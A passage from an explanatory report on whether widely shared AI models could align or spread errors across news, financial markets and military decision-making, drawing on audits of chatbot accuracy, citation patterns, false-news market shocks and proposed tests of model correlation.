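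Different audiences also received different facts. The researchers measured the distance between two versions as the share of their essential facts that appeared in only one of them. If one version keeps three facts and another keeps only two of those, the distance is one third, or 0.33. The average was between 0.21 and 0.29, depending on the model. In a story about turning empty buildings into affordable housing, one model's version for people with limited German mentioned that safety rules would still apply, but its version for young readers did not.

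Tailoring may not have caused all of these differences. Each model wrote only one version for each audience under each set of instructions, and two attempts at the same version might also have kept different facts.

### Ranking can concentrate attention or divide it

Many people never choose a newspaper. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 54% of people used social media and video networks for news, while 51% used news organisations' own websites and apps, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). The companies that run these networks can redirect attention by changing how they rank posts. Press Gazette reports that Facebook began growing again as a news source after a 2025 change made publishers' posts more prominent.

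A ranking system that promotes whatever is already popular concentrates attention, because a prominent article gets more clicks and the clicks keep it prominent. A system can also divide the audience by showing each person more of what that person liked before. Common measures of concentration don't show whether an audience is divided. If two outlets each get half of all visits, these measures give the same result whether everyone reads both or half the public reads only one and half reads only the other.

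Audits of search engines suggest that they can concentrate attention on a few outlets while users divide themselves by what they ask. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, cites studies in which results came mostly from a small number of popular outlets, regardless of the user's identity or personalisation settings. But people's searches differed in political slant, and so did the results.

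This is weaker evidence about social networks, where people mostly scroll through what appears instead of asking for it. Researchers could separate the two effects there by randomly giving some users a personalised feed and others a feed ranked by overall popularity. They would need to count both the outlets each group saw and the stories any two people had in common.

### Answers in place of articles

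Chatbots still reach far fewer people than social networks do. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, and only 1% called them their main source. Use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and it did not rise in the United Kingdom or the United States. These figures cover standalone chatbots, so they miss people who read an AI summary at the top of a search page.

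People also use chatbots to check the news. A third of people who got news from chatbots had asked one whether a source was reliable. If a newspaper used a similar model to write an article, the chatbot might accept a mistake that it would have made itself.

Readers can catch some mistakes by opening the original article. In 27 markets, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and 4%, a little under half of those users, said they always or often clicked through. Carragher and Carley cite an estimate that people click on only about one AI citation in 20. Both figures could be right, because one answer may contain many links, but people may also overstate how often they click through.

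#### Errors in the answers

The best-known test of accuracy is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages. They rated more than 3,000 answers and found major accuracy problems in 20%, according to ASIS International.

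The EBU and BBC reported that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. Poor sourcing was the most common, affecting 31%. Gemini had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants were each below 25%. The assistants have since changed, so these rates may be out of date.

These rates don't measure how often the assistants gave the same wrong answer. The assistants may have failed on different questions, or given different wrong answers to the same ones, and only a shared wrong answer could support a false consensus.

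#### Whether assistants cite the same outlets

Yang studied 366,087 citations from a website where people compared two AI systems' answers to the same question. The answers came from 12 models by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity between March and May 2025. News outlets received 9% of the citations. On a scale where 1 means that two models cite the same outlets in the same proportions, pairs of models from the same company scored 0.82–0.99, while pairs from different companies scored 0.11–0.58. OpenAI's models cited Reuters most often, Google's cited indiatimes.com and Perplexity's cited the BBC.

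This suggests that someone who asks several companies' assistants will get a wider range of outlets. The reporting may still be the same, because two outlets may carry the same agency story. All three companies' models also favoured outlets whose articles US Democrats share more often than Republicans do.

Carragher and Carley found more agreement. Within each country, they ranked news outlets by how often each of five AI systems cited them. The rankings of two systems typically had a correlation of 0.65. AI systems and readers both favour well-known outlets, so some agreement is natural. But each system's ranking had a correlation of only about 0.51 with the ranking by traffic. If popularity were all that two systems had in common, their rankings would have a correlation of about 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.26, rather than 0.65.

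The systems must therefore have something else in common. It could be similar training, similar search tools or the questions themselves, which all came from one mostly English collection. A list with many health questions would lead any system to outlets that cover health. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because two assistants can have different favourites and still rank most other outlets similarly.

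AI citations were also more concentrated than readers' visits, by a factor of 1.23 for Grok and 2.08 for Gemini. Carragher and Carley calculated that the study's index of US media concentration would rise by 33.3% if all search traffic passed through Google's AI summaries and followed the summaries' citations. By comparison, the index rose by 9.9% when Paramount Skydance bought Warner Bros. Discovery in October 2026, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner.

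That is a hypothetical extreme, since nobody has shown that traffic will follow citations. An AI answer has room for only a few sources, so it will tend to concentrate attention more than a long page of search results would.

Even if assistants cited the same outlets that readers visit, they could still repeat fewer of those outlets' claims. Wright and colleagues found that 27 LLMs produced a much narrower set of claims than a basic web search (cited in *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026). Peter and colleagues studied which climate solutions LLMs mention and found that a model specialised in climate change could preserve a wider range.

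Language can also divide audiences. When people asked AI systems questions in their own country's language, 16.7% of the citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% when the questions were in English. Russia and China accounted for most of the difference. A Russian and an American who asked the same assistant about a war could therefore get answers that cite opposing sources. However, Carragher and Carley found few citations to outlets in many countries, and they treat the findings about AI as hypotheses to test with data collected over time.

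### From text to opinion

Changes in the news don't always alter what people believe, but Russell and colleagues cite research showing that one opinion article can significantly shift readers' views, and that LLMs are often more persuasive than people. In the summer of 2025, they detected AI use in 4.6% of opinion articles in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, compared with 0.7% of the papers' other articles. Most of these AI-assisted opinion articles also contained human writing. A senator and a chief executive could use the same model to polish their articles and still argue for opposite policies.

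Users may not resist a slant that assistants share. In 1,534 comparisons between two AI answers that cited news, Yang found that neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited outlets significantly affected which answer users preferred. This suggests that users put little pressure on companies to correct a slant in their sources. It does not show that the slant changes anyone's mind.

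None of these studies tracked people's beliefs as AI changed the news they received. Researchers could randomly assign people to get their news from one of several AI assistants or from ordinary news sites, then ask them each week how likely they thought various uncertain events were. Suppose their estimates of the chance that a strait will close initially ranged from 20% to 80%. If the users of every assistant converged on 60% while the estimates of news site readers stayed scattered, the assistants would have produced a consensus. If one assistant's users converged on 30% and another's on 70%, the assistants would have divided the public into groups that agreed internally.

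The researchers would also need to keep asking people for their estimates after the navy had reopened the strait. If the estimates fell as soon as the news reported the reopening, people would have shared a mistake that facts could correct. If the estimates fell and then rose again as assistants repeated the old story, that would be evidence of steering.

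## Whether one consensus could act on all three at once

If AI assistants convinced the public that a strait was about to close, traders and intelligence analysts might come to believe it too, because they also read the news. A single consensus would also require events in one institution to change decisions in the others, and all three to settle on the outcome that the models' output favoured. News, markets and war affected one another long before LLMs, but it is much less certain that AI could give them a common direction.

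### One supplier with three kinds of customer

OpenAI already supplies markets, militaries and news systems. OpenAI (2025) announced that the Spanish bank BBVA would extend ChatGPT to all 120,000 of its employees and use OpenAI's models for work including risk analysis. OpenAI (2026) reported that about 100,000 of them were using ChatGPT by June 2026.

OpenAI's *How news organizations are using AI to advance their vital missions* (2026) describes several large news organisations that use the same company's models. The Associated Press (AP) uses them to scan overnight news and help verify images and videos. Journalists at the German newspaper WELT use them to help check facts and assess which information is reliable before writing a story. The Philadelphia Inquirer has a tool that ranks developments at public meetings by newsworthiness, using criteria its journalists wrote.

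At the end of August 2026, the Pentagon added a version of ChatGPT to its AI platform, GenAI.mil, which by then had 1.7 million users (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*).

A flaw in one company's models could therefore reach a loan analyst, an editor and an officer in the same week. That would give markets, news systems and militaries a common source of error, but it would not make them influence one another. The analyst, editor and officer also use the models for different work.

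The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT keeps users' data within its own environment, and OpenAI does not train models on that data. This closes one possible feedback loop, because a mistaken military document can't enter the training data of the models that banks and newsrooms use unless somebody publishes it.

### False news and real prices

The link from news to markets is the easiest to document. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by about 1%, from 14,697 to 14,554, and quickly recovered, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic* (Gambini, 2015) reports that the broader S&P 500 index lost more than $136 billion in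 value within seconds. It quotes media scholar Tero Karppi, who warned of unpredictable consequences when computers act on what spreads on Twitter faster than people can respond.

Ten years later, in May 2023, deepfake images of smoke beside the Pentagon briefly caused a sell-off, according to Hetzner (2023).

In both cases the news affected the market, and in April 2025 the market affected the news as well. A false claim spread on X that Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs for every country except China. The table combines the times from Connecticut Public (2025) and Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*.

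| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:12 | Shares rally, and traders cheer on the floor of the stock exchange |
| 10:13 | An X account with over 850,000 followers repeats the claim |
| 10:15 | An anchor on the business channel CNBC reads it out and says the channel will try to find the source |
| 10:18 | CNBC puts the claim on screen as a headline |
| 10:20 | Reuters reports it, citing CNBC |

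Many investors use software that searches headlines for signals to buy or sell, and CNBC mentioned the claim to explain why shares were rising, according to Axios. CNBC later said it had been "chasing the news of the market moves". One of its employees wrongly believed someone had confirmed the claim. Shares tumbled when the White House denied it, Euronews (2025) reported.

The coupling went in both directions, since an unverified claim moved prices and the price movement helped put the claim on television. Someone who read Reuters, watched CNBC and followed share prices might have counted three pieces of evidence when there was only one. But the loop did not require LLMs, and it stopped once the White House spoke.

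### Where AI has entered the links

AI has made false market news easier to produce. In August 2026 a Chinese regulator penalised a trader who had used AI to write 17 false articles in November 2023 about a producer of soda ash, a chemical used to make glass. Some claimed that a broken boiler had halted production, and others that an earthquake had damaged the factory. The trader was dealing in soda ash futures at the time and made 85,000 yuan, according to 金融界's *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚* (2026). The articles had fewer than 9,000 views in total by the day after publication. In this case a person used AI to carry out their own plan, as people who expect humans to do the steering would predict.

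A case from February 2025 is closer to a self-reinforcing error. False market claims circulated online, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek repeated them, and its answers became material for more false claims (Caixin Global, 2025). The loop had no strong effect on the model, however. When Caixin asked the chatbot which companies were working with DeepSeek, it fairly consistently replied that such information had to come from official announcements, news reports or the companies.

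People can also use AI to fabricate the military event itself. In August 2026 Trump posted an AI-generated video of an attack on Iran's Kharg Island, a key hub for oil exports. Several hours later there was no evidence that an attack had happened, according to the Irish Examiner's *Trump posts AI video of Iran's Kharg in 'smithereens'* (2026). The OECD's *AI-Generated Video of False Military Attack on Iran's Kharg Island* (2026) lists the video as an AI incident that risked escalating the conflict. A president's post about an oil terminal can reach newsrooms, oil traders and foreign armed forces at once, but the video alone is not evidence that any of them acted on it.

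The link from news to intelligence is the hardest to document because governments keep their assessments secret, but analysts who use public sources do face a growing supply of fakes. The Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026) describes how the war between the United States and Iran produced fabricated satellite images and fake drone footage, often seen by millions.

### Betting on battles

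Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, connect war, money and news more directly. CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* (2026) reports that by mid-May 2026, people had used one such site, Polymarket, to bet more than $1 billion that year on military decisions and outcomes. The suspected insider accounts won 98% of their bets. If insiders' bets move the odds, anyone watching, including a journalist or an enemy, may learn about a secret plan.

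In November 2025, somebody edited a widely used online map of the war in Ukraine to show a Russian advance that had not happened. Polymarket used the map to settle a bet on the town of Myrnohrad, and the false advance disappeared after the bet paid out, 404 Media reported. The Institute for the Study of War, the think tank that produces the map, said the edit was unauthorised and did not affect official assessments, according to NV's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* (2025).

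People betting on a market can also put pressure on reporters. Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground on 10 March 2026. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, Fabian (2026) recounted that gamblers who stood to lose money threatened to kill him unless he changed the story. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he was frightened enough to consider changing it.

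These people wanted a particular version of events for their own reasons and did not need a shared AI model. Their actions matter to the fear of a consensus because an AI system that reads maps, odds and news reports could count one person's fraud as three agreeing sources.

### Whether an error could travel all the way round

A mistake can sustain itself across all three institutions only if each one passes on enough of it to the next. Suppose a false report leads newsrooms to raise their estimate of the chance of a blockade by ten percentage points. Traders then raise their own estimate by 80% as much, intelligence analysts raise theirs by 80% of the traders' increase, and newsrooms respond with 80% of the analysts' increase. The effect that returns to the newsrooms is 10 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 5.1 points after one circuit and 2.6 points after two.

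If the analysts have satellite images and adopt only 10% of the traders' change, 0.6 of the ten points would come back. But newsrooms and traders can still influence each other directly. If each adopts 80% of the other's change, 6.4 of the ten points would come back. A lasting loop between news and markets is therefore easier to produce than one that includes the military. The 2025 tariff rumour was a loop between news and markets.

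### What a change of supplier would remove

An obvious precaution is for banks, newsrooms and armed forces to buy from different companies. Ross and colleagues provide a way to calculate how much this could help. They divide the remainder of each agent's action, the part that doesn't respond to mispricing, into three parts:

- A family part, which comes from a model's design and training and is common to every model in its family.
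- An environmental part, which comes from circumstances that affect every agent, such as the same news.
- A private part, which belongs to one agent alone.

Suppose the family part has a variance of 0.3, the environmental part 0.2 and the remaining part 0.5, for a total of 1. The correlation between two agents is the variance they share divided by the total. Two agents from the same family share the family and environmental parts, so their correlation is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Two agents from different families share only the environmental part, so their correlation is 0.2.

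If a bank and a newspaper use the same family of models and the newspaper switches to another, the correlation between them falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Some correlation remains because they still read the same reports. If both switch to the same new family, the correlation stays at 0.5.

For a large number of agents spread equally over *k* families, the private parts average out and the risk floor is 0.2 + 0.3/*k*:

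| Model families in equal use | Risk floor | Equivalent number of independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 4.3 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 5.0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few families, and adding more suppliers cannot bring the correlation below 0.2. Reducing it further requires different information. Two agents from the same family that read unrelated sources would have a correlation of 0.3, since they share only the family part. A defence ministry with its own model and its own intelligence sources could avoid both kinds of shared error.

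The calculation assumes that errors specific to one model family are unrelated to those specific to another. If rival companies train on the same web pages, their models will share some of these errors, and changing suppliers will help less than the table indicates.

The environmental part also includes more than news. In the simulated market, it came mainly from the agents' identical starting portfolios, which made them run out of cash or shares at similar times. Banks, newspapers and armies have little in common in this respect, so an estimate from a market of identical traders could overstate what they share. If a false report reached them all, the estimate could instead be too low.

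### What pulls the three apart

Institutions can share a mistaken belief and still make different decisions, because they have different goals. If newsrooms, markets and militaries all think a strait is closed, an editor looks for an interview, a trader buys oil and an admiral moves ships. Those decisions might reinforce one another, but the trader could also sell to a buyer willing to overpay, and the admiral could reopen the route.

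Opposed parties may drive each other further apart even if they use similar models. Ross and colleagues give the example of medical billing, where hospitals' AI systems seek the highest payment and insurers' systems look for reasons to refuse it. If the hospitals' systems all learn to exploit the same ambiguous rule, the insurers' systems may learn from those claims to refuse more of them, and both bills and paperwork increase. The example is theoretical, but it is plausible that similarity within each side of a dispute could produce conflict instead of consensus, including between rival armies.

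Models developed in different countries could form separate national consensuses, especially where governments control what models learn or may say. This safeguard against a single consensus is uncertain, because a model's country of origin predicted little about its choices in nuclear scenarios.

Secret data and clumsy technology both separate the military from markets and news systems. One US official told Vincent that GenAI.mil didn't let other programs connect to it and couldn't work inside an email inbox. Such limits frustrate staff, but they also make it harder for errors to spread into or out of the system.

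Differences in speed also protect institutions. The 2013 tweet moved shares in seconds, and Reuters picked up the tariff rumour eight minutes after the rally began. Suppose a false report lasts ten minutes and a ministry updates its assessment once a day, at a time unrelated to the report. The update has a 0.7% chance (10/1,440) of falling within those ten minutes. A system that updates every five minutes would take in the false report every time. Armed forces that use AI to react faster therefore give up some of this protection. But if a slow institution does absorb a mistake, it may keep it long after others have corrected it.

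### Changing the model

The best time for a test is when a supplier replaces a widely used model. Suppose the new model's estimates of the chance that a strait will close within a month are ten percentage points higher than the old model's. A bank, a newspaper and a ministry all receive the new model on the same day, and their own estimates rise by five points. If the estimates of similar institutions that use other models don't change, the new model probably caused the rise.

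This would be good evidence that one model can move all three, but not that the three influence one another. To test for such influence, the supplier would have to update only the newspaper's model. If the bank's and the ministry's estimates then rose too, the change must have reached them through the news or some other link. Suppliers could make either test more reliable by randomly choosing which customers get an update first.

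If institutions shift towards a more accurate model's answers, they may just be improving their own. Researchers would therefore need to include questions the new model got wrong, and check whether institutions followed it on those too.

The Pentagon's move away from Anthropic's models offers a partial test, because offices switched at different times. About 90% of the classified work had moved by September 2026, and the part on Maven had moved months earlier, according to Vincent. If, for example, offices that switched early went from judging 20% of ambiguous ships hostile to 30%, while offices still using the old model went from 20% to 22%, the switch would account for about eight points of the ten-point rise. The other two might reflect events that affected everyone.

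But the offices that switched early may have done different work from those that switched later, and the United States fought a war with Iran in the same year. The Pentagon also moved its users to more than one new model, which would make any common shift harder to detect.

### Watching what happens after a disturbance

In both 2013 and 2025, a false report moved prices, and they moved back once people learned the truth. If a consensus were steering the market, learning the truth would move prices only temporarily, and they would then return towards the level the false report had produced.

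To look for this, researchers would need cases where something pushed the estimates down and cases where something pushed them up. Suppose the facts support a 10% chance that a strait will close, but all three institutions settle on 60%. A reassuring announcement lowers their estimates to 20%, and on another occasion a false alarm raises them to 80%. If the estimates return to 60% both times, and no new facts justify it, something is holding them there. If they just take a long time to fall to 10%, the institutions are slow to correct an error, but nothing is steering them.

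Changing the model would help show why the estimates settle where they do. If they settle at 30% under a new model, the old model was at least part of the cause. If they still settle at 60%, the cause could be a bias both models share or a human habit that predates them. Comparing these results with estimates from institutions that don't use AI would help distinguish between those two explanations.

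Researchers could test this in a simulation with real editors, traders and analysts. In some groups everyone would use the same AI model, in others people would use different models, and in the rest nobody would use AI. The organisers would introduce a false report, such as news of a blockade, then correct it and track everyone's decisions for several days. They could also hide share prices from some editors, or headlines from some analysts, to find out which flow of information lets the error persist. Participants might be more careful than they are at work, so the results would need checking against real decisions.

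### Who holds the data

To study real decisions, researchers would need precisely timed records of which model version each institution used, what it asked, how the model answered, and what the staff decided. No single organisation holds all of these records.

AI suppliers know when they change a model, but may not see how a customer uses it, especially if the customer is an army with a closed system. Banks have records of loans and trades, which financial regulators can often demand. Newspapers publish their articles but rarely disclose which ones involved AI, so researchers would also need drafts and editing logs to find out. Military assessments are mostly classified.

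Investigators with security clearance could analyse the military records and release only the size and timing of any change. Banks and newspapers could do the same to protect customers and confidential sources. All three would have to agree beforehand on which questions to compare, because a change in loan approvals has no obvious equivalent in headlines.

Ross and colleagues propose the more modest step of auditing correlation across many models as well as testing each model separately. Auditors would give the models the same scenarios, measure whether their unexplained responses moved together, and then vary the information each model receives. In the earlier example, giving two models from one family unrelated information would lower their correlation by 0.2, the environmental part. A regulator could use the results to decide whether to encourage a wider choice of suppliers or of information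 sources.

Ross and colleagues also raise the possibility of requiring companies to disclose where their models came from, which would help auditors recognise when differently named products share training data or a parent model. The Gradient Institute suggests treating unanimous answers to new or ambiguous questions as a possible warning sign and checking them with human reviewers or fixed rules instead of another similar model.

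These audits would measure how alike models are much better than anyone can now, but they would not measure transmission or coupling. Correlation misses a constant bias, so auditors should also report the direction and average size of models' errors wherever later events show the right answer. Auditors would also have to test the versions of the models that armed forces use.

Finding a high correlation might not persuade anyone to change models. Ross and colleagues point out that each organisation has a reason to use the most capable model available, even if everyone would be safer with more variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan described a similar problem in hiring.
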